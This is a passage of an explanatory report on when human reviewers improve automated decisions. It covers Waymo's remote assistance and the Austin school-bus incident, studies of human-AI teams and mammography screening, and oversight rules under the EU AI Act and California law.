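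| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. For advice, the time the worker takes to look and respond probably matters much more than the transmission delay. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 67 metres in the five seconds a worker might need to answer. A worker's answer can be out of date when it arrives, but moving Waymo's Philippine centres to Arizona would save only a tenth of a second each way.

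The newsletter *Changing Lanes* argues that the existence of remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting. That seems right, since Waymo described its system publicly in 2024. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that when Waymo denies operating its cars remotely, it rules out only full remote control. A worker who never steers a car can still influence where it goes, so the important question is how often the advice is wrong.

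Waymo must have some idea of how reliable its remote workers are, because it scores them on correctness and handling time, reviews samples of their work, and withdraws certification from those who make mistakes until they have retrained. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice, but Waymo's account of the audit includes no error rate.

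### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had driven past, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

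When the NTSB published this account in March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause, and it did not explain why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The worker was in Michigan, not the Philippines, so they probably had a US licence. A slow connection also seems an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, and an image a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

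The three cars that passed between the bus and the Waymo car may also have blocked the cameras' view or made it look as if traffic was free to go. The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" to either would have produced the same answer. The NTSB has not confirmed any of these explanations.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the worker's mistake was not unusual. But the software had already stopped the car, and the car drove on only after the worker answered.

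### Software failures and human error

Most of the available evidence suggests that software caused Waymo's other school-bus violations. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation, which does not mention remote workers. Waymo said that a software release, which reached most cars in mid-September, had changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault. It finished updating the cars on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

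It may also be incomplete. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many videos the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed for the bus. A car must have waited before it can wrongly drive on, so these cases suggest a further fault. They don't suggest that a remote worker was to blame, because a car that drives straight past has hardly any time to request advice.

The violations continued after the update. According to correspondence published by NHTSA, Austin's school district counted 19, five of them after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that Waymo had not yet updated. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the total had reached 24 by 20 January 2026. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running,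 and the company declined.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had completed the update. The regulator also plans to determine what caused these later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). That could show how many of them followed a remote worker's answer, a figure nobody has published. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

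The difference between software failures and human errors matters because remote workers can't correct a decision that the software doesn't refer to them. In May 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to NHTSA, another recall that year concerned software that could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. If the software doesn't flag such a situation as doubtful, no worker sees it, just as airport screeners who view only the bags that raise an alarm don't see threats in the others.

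Remote advice can still prevent many errors while adding some of its own. In an invented example, Waymo's cars meet 10,000 school buses with their signals on, and the software alone would wrongly pass 100 of them. It requests help with 500 of the buses, including 90 of those 100, and the workers answer 2% of the requests wrongly. If the cars follow every answer, they wrongly pass 10 buses because of workers' mistakes and 10 more because the software didn't request help. Violations fall from 100 to 20, but human error now causes half of them. The real numbers could be better or worse, but the example shows that a case like Austin's can occur even when workers make the system safer overall.

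### Would the car refuse bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt such assurances.

The assurance that the car can reject bad advice is most convincing when the advice would cause a collision. If a cyclist rides into a path the worker proposed, the car's sensors detect the cyclist independently of the worker. Waymo also reports that it tests every software release for whether the cars refuse unsafe paths.

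In Austin, however, the worker did not propose a path. The worker answered a question about what the software was looking at, and the software presumably asked because its own evidence did not settle the matter. Suppose it puts the chance that the bus's signals are on at 60%, and workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are on are

(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.03

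or a chance of about 3%. To still consider it as likely as not that the signals were on, the software would have to have been 98% sure before it asked. With that much confidence it would seldom need to ask, except as a precaution. Software that trusts its workers about as much as they deserve will therefore follow most of their wrong answers.

Waymo has not published how its software uses a worker's answer, so the real calculation may be quite different. A 3% chance of illegally passing a bus while children board is arguably too high a risk to take to save half a minute. The car could wait until the bus's stop arms fold in, or the software could ask a second worker. But the second worker would see the same video, so whatever misled the first might mislead the second too.

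Driverless cars send some requests so that a person can relax the software's usual caution. May Mobility's workers can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior", according to the company's letter to Markey. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but a worker can guide one onto a driveway to make room for a lorry. In such cases the software can still check for obstacles, but it can't use its normal rule to judge the advice, because the worker's job was to decide whether to make an exception to that rule.

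### Too many questions at once

The number of workers who are busy at any moment is, on average,

cars on the road × requests per car per hour × hours per answer

Suppose all 3,000 of Waymo's cars are on the road, each asks for help twice an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars would send 6,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 50 workers busy. A staff of 70 could handle that, but if requests tripled, the company would need 150. The request rate and answer time are assumptions, because Waymo publishes neither, and the true workload is lower if cars withdraw most of their questions before anyone answers.

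With only 70 workers, each answering 120 questions an hour, the cars would get 8,400 answers an hour. A waiting car does not send new questions, so the queue would eventually stop growing. By then about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars would be waiting for an answer or receiving one, and each request would take about 11 minutes instead of 30 seconds.

Requests for help tend to even out across a large fleet when they arrive independently, but a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but a car might first request confirmation from a worker and wait for the reply before proceeding.

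This worked for several hours. But from about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't continue without outside help. Not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights, and Waymo notes that some cars may only have been stuck in traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to move the rest, and emergency workers moved two cars.

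Waymo did not give the number of requests or the waiting times, so we can't calculate how many more workers it would have needed. The event qualifies the companies' claim that their cars can drive safely without remote help. The stationary cars may have been safe in the narrow sense that they did not enter a junction when they shouldn't have, but they were still obstacles in a city whose emergency department had asked people to stay at home.

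Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in questions about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there ask less often. These changes should reduce queues more cheaply than keeping 80 extra workers on standby. But cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check, which is an improvement only if the software is good at recognising them. Waymo reports that its software correctly recognised the vast majority that day.

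Nobody has published data on whether remote workers make more mistakes when requests pile up. Airport screeners' hit rates fell over a session only when they worked through many images per minute. Waymo scores handling time, which could add to the pressure to answer quickly, but its system also lets tired workers log out and passes their tasks to others.

### When the remote worker drives

Remote drivers make a different kind of error, because they have to react in time. The best public data come from Las Vegas, where the company Vay rents out cars that its staff drive remotely. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 14,292 km of driving on public roads by 25 trainee remote drivers. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when necessary.

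The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of remote drivers' mistakes, about once every 78 km or three and a half hours. Some remote drivers braked too late for a sign or a red light, and others drifted out of their lane or did not react properly to other traffic. The conditions were easy, with daylight, dry weather and speed limits of 35 mph or less, and the cars averaged only 21 km/h.

The intervention rate fell sharply over a driver's first 400 km of remote driving and then levelled off. The drivers presumably learned to cope with the video delay and limited physical feedback. But all 25 drivers contributed data from the first 200 km, and only 16 from beyond 500 km. If weaker drivers left the programme early, part of the improvement came from their departure.

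In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, a longer paper on the same interventions, Hans and Adamy (2025) found that experienced remote drivers also braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. This supports the idea that they learned.

A safety driver may step in early as a precaution, so an intervention can't be counted as a crash. But the count leaves out interventions for technical faults, and those faults would also endanger a car with nobody inside. Hans works for Vay, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary drivers with someone beside them ready to take over. The results therefore can't show whether remote driving is more dangerous than normal driving, but they suggest that a driving licence alone is not enough preparation.

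Robotaxi companies use remote driving much more sparingly. Tesla's workers can take control of a car only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's letter to Markey. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. The speed limit makes serious injuries less likely, but a car at 10 mph still travels more than a metre in a quarter of a second, far enough to hit a post that the worker saw slightly too late. Waymo has a tool that would let a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

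### What crash records leave out

By Waymo's own count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That record would be hard to achieve if remote workers often caused serious crashes.

The record can't show how accurate the workers are, because it describes the cars and the workers together. Nobody has run the same fleet without remote advice. Avoiding most crashes also depends on braking and steering within a second or two, which the software does without the workers' advice. A worker's mistake may lead only to a delay, a detour or an illegal manoeuvre that hurts nobody. If workers answered 600 questions an hour and got 1% wrong, they would make about 1,000 mistakes a week, and the crash statistics might include none of them.

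A long record also combines miles driven on many versions of the software. As Koopman notes, Waymo's cars drove most of their miles on earlier versions, so the total is a weak guide to the current version. The school-bus fault of September 2025 appeared after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

The figures on traffic violations are less favorable, but just as hard to interpret. Koopman compares the 24 school-bus violations in Austin with Waymo's local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives a rate of 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. But a Waymo car drives about 1,300 miles a week. If a private car drives 250, Waymo's rate per mile is a little over twice the human rate, rather than twelve times. Also, only the violation on 12 January is known to have followed a remote worker's wrong answer.

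To measure the workers' reliability directly, a company would have to count how many answers they give, how many are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the cars follow. It could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests, much as airports project fake weapons into X-ray images. Waymo already uses recordings of real events to train its workers. With 10,000 of these test scenes, a company could measure an error rate of about 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

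## When does a human reviewer improve on the machine alone?

A human reviewer makes a machine's decisions more accurate only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Across many fields, people usually do this when they are better than the machine at the task, and usually fail when the machine is better. They can also succeed when they have information the machine lacks.

Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share s of its correct answers. The two together are more accurate than the machine alone if

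(1 − a) × c > a × s

If the machine is right 73% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if c, the share of the machine's errors they correct, is more than 2.7 times s, the share of its correct decisions they wrongly overturn. If the machine is right 99% of the time, c has to be more than 99 times s. A reviewer who raises accuracy with the first machine can therefore lower it with the second.

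This test measures overall accuracy, so it does not settle whether a human reviewer improves on the machine at a checkpoint, where missing a threat is far worse than an unnecessary search.

### Better than the human, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It tested for "human augmentation", where the pair does better than the person alone, and "synergy", where the pair does better than either alone. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive number favours the pair.

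| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

A person working with an AI can easily do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In another experiment with the same design and an AI that was also right 73% of the time, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors that the AI made per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest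 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

The test that matters depends on the alternatives. If a person has to make the decision anyway, it is enough that the machine helps them. But an airport that could search every flagged bag automatically needs to know whether letting screeners dismiss alarms improves on that. It can't learn this from a vendor who shows only that screeners do better with the detector than without it.

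In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in on-screen alarm resolution. The analysis is less informative about rare threats, because it pools general measures such as accuracy and quality. The second test is also slightly too strict, because its standard is the higher of two measured scores, which may be higher partly by luck.

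The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The person and AI together again did better than the person alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation, and just three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance.

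*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception, in which people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they did on their own, even on questions that the AI could not solve. Part of the benefit seems to come from the exchange, in which the AI clarifies a problem that the person then solves. A security screener who gets a red frame from the machine and has 15 seconds to decide can't have such an exchange.

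### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI in a search for rare targets comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, software rated the risk of each scan and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk.

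In mammography screening, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Using AI also reduced readings by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

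This is a clear success on the first test, in a real screening programme. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it can't settle the second test. Another trial in the same review, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to settling it. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have raised detection by about 6%, but the margins of error overlap. "AI alone" also involved people, because the scans that the AI flagged went to a conference of radiologists.

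Reading mammograms, like searching baggage, is a visual search for rare targets in cluttered images, with software that marks suspicious areas. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the radiologists' job as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and no sign of cancer in most of them.

But cancers are far more common than bombs. The trial's figures imply about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist who reads 300 scans a week would see two or three a week. About 30% of the women called back for more tests had cancer. If a checkpoint had the same hit and false-alarm rates, and one bag in 100,000 held a bomb, about one in 1,900 flagged bags would contain a bomb.

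Radiologists also have more time. In a study described in *ESR Essentials*, they took about two and a half minutes per case, with or without AI. They can also learn about their misses, because a cancer they overlook will usually be diagnosed later. Tumours don't adapt to the software, whereas an attacker can try to find out what it misses and pack a bag accordingly.

We therefore can't use the 80.5% figure to predict what screeners would achieve. The trial used the software to direct more human attention to the riskiest scans, while a person still looked at every scan. That approach could carry over to airports. One screener could view low-risk bags and two could view high-risk ones, instead of no one viewing the bags that don't trigger an alarm.

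### Does requiring human review make a system safer?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that human reviewers usually don't improve on the machine alone. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". London police using live face recognition, for example, believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often override an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which leads to more people in jail.

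On this view, required review does harm by giving "a false sense of security", which leads governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. Green writes that if an algorithm is so poor that people must often override it, the remedy is to improve it or stop using it. Green also does not want to hand decisions to machines alone. Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to publish evidence that it is suitable and that the proposed human review works, and then get public approval.

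*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes people who caught a machine's errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They had never seen the true scores, so they must have used other information. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

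Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report the system had marked for mandatory investigation. They investigated 57% of the reports it had marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked reports.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the Allegheny result to the workers' access to the call and the original records, the time they had to read them, and their experience of deciding without a score. The fault was also unusually easy to correct because it had garbled data that the workers could look up for themselves. A screener looking at an ambiguous X-ray image has no second source, but the colleague who opens the bag does, as did the people who checked Angela Lipps's bank records. Green mentions the Allegheny result briefly and responds that in other research an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

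A third position is that review works only under certain conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
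- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Many of the failures in airports and cars fit this list. Screeners who see only the bags that trigger alarms have no causal power over the rest, and those who faced bombs hidden in electronic devices lacked epistemic access. As an example of failed self-control, Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind would wander. A screener whose employer rewards speed may not have fitting intentions.

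A designer can use the list to look for weak points, but not to predict how many errors a reviewer will catch. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. After any failure, it is therefore easy to conclude that some condition was not met. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework with some of the same contributors, ties effectiveness to fewer or less severe harms, which can in principle be measured.

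These positions conflict less than they seem to. Green's claim is about what usually happens, and the hotline workers met most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody has measured whether the review works. Green would not let an agency rely on it. That restriction seems right where the review is the reason for accepting a machine that would otherwise be too dangerous, as with Uber's test cars. It is less compelling where the person can only add protection, as when a screener looks for more threats in bags that will be searched anyway.

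### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer tends to notice evidence that supports it. Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first avoids this and need not take longer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) found that radiologists who made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output took no longer, but rated its advice as less useful.

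A first judgement helps only if the procedure uses it well. It backfired in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, where agreement counted as confirmation. A safer procedure would treat disagreement as a reason to check further, but would not treat agreement as proof.

Screeners could record their own judgment before seeing the detector's, since they often decide within a few seconds. If the screener and the detector each flag 10% of harmless bags independently, they disagree on 18% of them, and only those bags need a second look or a search. However, the detector's red frame can't guide the screener's first look. The method is useless for a driver, because the car acts before the driver could record an opinion. A remote worker could use it when the car is stopped. The software would prompt the worker to identify the vehicle ahead and describe what its signals are doing, without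 suggesting an answer.

### A second, independent reviewer

Two people catch more than one, but not as much as they would if their errors were independent. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 Danish mammograms, in which the first radiologist found 63.7% of the cancers. Adding a second radiologist, with arbitration when the two disagreed, raised this to 73.9% with almost no change in false alarms. The second reading recovered 28% of the cancers the first had missed. If the second radiologist had been equally good and made independent errors, the two could have found 87% between them. Some of the cancers were probably invisible to both, and arbitration may have rejected some correct findings.

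An AI can be a better second reviewer than another person if it makes different mistakes from the first reviewer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI, because the two made different mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) notes that such gains are well documented when a formula combines independent judgements. Problems arise when a person sees the AI's advice and decides how to use it.

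Independence can be measured. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for software security that also works for a detector and a screener:

ρ = P(both miss) / (P(machine misses) × P(person misses))

A value of 1 means the errors are independent, and a higher value means they coincide more often than chance would predict. In the earlier example, 6% of threats got past both the machine and the person, instead of the 2% expected if the errors were independent, so ρ is 3. Ghanem points out that ρ depends on both the reviewer and the machine, so the same reviewer can be a good check on one machine and a poor check on another. An airport that replaces its detector should measure ρ again.

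A second reviewer roughly doubles the labour, unless that reviewer is a machine. In remote screening, two people could view the same bag at once, so screening would not take much longer. Two people can't vote on whether to brake within two seconds, though a second person in a test car can still keep the driver attentive. In remote assistance, a second opinion suits questions that can safely wait, like the one about the Austin school bus.

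### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If the machine handles the easy cases, reviewers have more time for the rest. This works only if the machine is unsure in the cases it gets wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer questions about patients' records and tested which answers to send to a clinician. Two agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%.

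The danger is that no person sees the machine's confident errors. Norwegian data suggest that this danger can be small in mammography. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on a sample of 13,896 examinations with an unusually high share of cancers. The AI gave its lowest risk score to 21.9% of the examinations, which included 26 of the 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening, and the other 23 were found later. Leaving these scans to the AI would have saved about a fifth of the reading and missed three of the 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening.

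The same calculation would be useful for baggage. Showing screeners only some bags means missing the threats they would have found in the others, but there may be far fewer of these than the software misses. This could change once attackers learn what the software clears.

Of these remedies, referral is best suited to fast work. Image on alarm and Waymo's requests for advice are already forms of it. Referral can't help the driver of a Level 2 car, because the car usually gives no warning of its errors.

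### Planting known errors

Reviewers rarely find out what they missed. By planting errors, employers can show reviewers what they missed and measure how many they catch. Threat image projection does this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. To test whether screeners catch the detector's errors, some planted bombs have to appear without the red frame the detector uses to mark threats, and some frames have to mark the wrong object. Otherwise, screeners will only learn that the detector is right.

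The evidence that telling people the correct answer after each case improves joint performance is indirect. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with this feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). These estimates are uncertain, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else about the ten papers could explain the result.

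Planting errors takes some time, and reviewers have to accept being deliberately misled now and then. If the planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may also come to trust the machine too little. At a rate of 3%, a lane that screens 300 bags an hour would show nine planted threats an hour, few enough for the screener to deal with each in seconds.

Deliberately causing a driving system to fail on the road is unsafe because the driver might not react, but drivers can experience such failures in a simulator or on a test track. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that training with a system's errors helps people recognise them later. However, a driver who expects a failure during training may still not expect one after months of uneventful commuting.

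## What does the law require of human reviewers, and who answers for their errors?

A law can require that a human reviewer be present, that the reviewer be qualified, or that someone show the review works. Most rules on human review cover only the first two. Aviation security comes closest to requiring evidence that the review works, because airports must test their screeners regularly. When review fails, the reviewer may be prosecuted while the company that designed the arrangement is not, as happened after Uber's crash in Tempe. A 2024 UK law moves much of this responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the vehicle.

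### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known general rule on human review. It applies to "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes many systems for face recognition, policing, hiring and border control. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it safely.

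They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy for it. Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore a face-matching system's labels, and the students still followed them to some extent. A screener may likewise know that people trust unflagged bags too much and still not know which ones to doubt.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Specialists interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warn that oversight can't address every risk, since it depends on people having those qualities.

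Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to count the errors that overseers catch. A company might try to comply by providing a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, even if overseers accepted nearly every wrong answer. A court could read "effectively" more strictly, but the duty does not yet apply.

### Two people for some face matches

The Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate, which only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

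EU or national law can also waive the second confirmation in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A government could therefore waive the rule in policing, where false matches do some of the worst damage, including wrongful arrests like that of Angela Lipps.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers make mistakes on the same faces. Reviewers accepted 21% of false matches at the strictest setting in the test by Edakoth and colleagues. If every pair of faces were equally hard, two independent reviewers would both accept about 4%. If half of the pairs fooled 40% of reviewers and the other half fooled only 2%, the average would still be 21%, but two reviewers would both accept about 8%. Separate confirmation should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but both know from the start that the software has reported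 a match.

### When the Act applies, and to what

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU product safety law, they start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

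Article 14 will not apply directly to baggage scanners or cars after either date, because the EU has separate laws on aviation security and vehicle approval. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to equipment those laws cover. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account, including human oversight. A future rule on bag-scanning software could therefore include something like Article 14, but the Commission has some freedom over what to include.

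A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles allows a "remote intervention operator" to assist a vehicle but not to drive it.

### Screeners have to pass tests

Before operating an X-ray machine at a European airport, a screener must pass a standardised test of image interpretation. Certification lasts three years at most. To renew it, the screener must pass an image test again and have their performance at work evaluated. In between, screeners need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, unless they train on the job through threat image projection. The rules also limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, though research on baggage screening offers little support for that particular limit.

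In the United States, federal law requires new screeners to complete 40 hours of classroom instruction, or an equivalent programme, and 60 hours of on-the-job training, followed by an exam. They have a proficiency review every year. A screener who fails an operational test may not return to the task tested before completing remedial training.

These rules measure whether reviewers find threats, a measurement Article 14 doesn't expressly require. But a good score on an image test doesn't show how well a screener catches the detector's mistakes unless the test includes such mistakes.

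### California's rules for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026, which it describes as the most comprehensive in the country (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets rules for test fleets that treat remote drivers much like drivers in the car. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean record, and the company must assess the risk of fatigue. A remote assistant, who only advises the vehicle, needs a valid driving licence and company training for each type of request. The rules don't limit where assistants work or how many vehicles each may serve, but the company must explain to the DMV how it decides the number of assistants on duty.

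The DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says it dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants don't drive, and because frequent staff turnover would make permits a burden. The loss may be small, because a permit would mainly have let the state check driving records, and someone with a perfect record can still misread a school bus's signals on a screen. But without permits or an outside test, the company alone judges whether its assistants are good enough.

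Companies must also submit a description of their safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are acceptably safe. For driverless cars, it must include the average and longest communication delays between vehicle and assistant, and the tests showing that the system copes with them. This helps show that the check works, but the delay figures don't show whether the assistant's answers are correct.

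The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every "disengagement", meaning every time someone switched off the automated driving. It argued that these counts mixed real failures with routine or precautionary takeovers. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. The new count should be a better measure of serious faults in the vehicles. But the old reports were also one of the few public records of how often test drivers stepped in, and some of the mistakes drivers catch may not qualify as malfunctions.

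### What California's legislature left out

A second set of rules will take effect in California on 1 July 2028. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California (CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026)).

An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required the same of remote assistants. It also set a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. An amendment described by the California Legislature loosened this to one for every five. With 3,000 cars on the road, these ratios would require 1,000 or 600 workers on duty, whereas Waymo had about 70 for a fleet of that size. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation objected to such fixed mandates and to treating remote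 drivers and assistants alike.

The final law sets no ratio. Its location rule covers only remote drivers, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. This fits poorly with the law's preamble, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). In it, the legislature found that people "providing remote input" to vehicles must also be in the United States to reduce delays.

Instead of meeting a ratio of staff to cars, companies must have enough staff to respond "immediately" to every request for support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the connection. This is a better goal because a ratio doesn't reflect how often the cars need help. But the law doesn't define "immediately", and pressure to answer quickly could lead staff to give more wrong answers.

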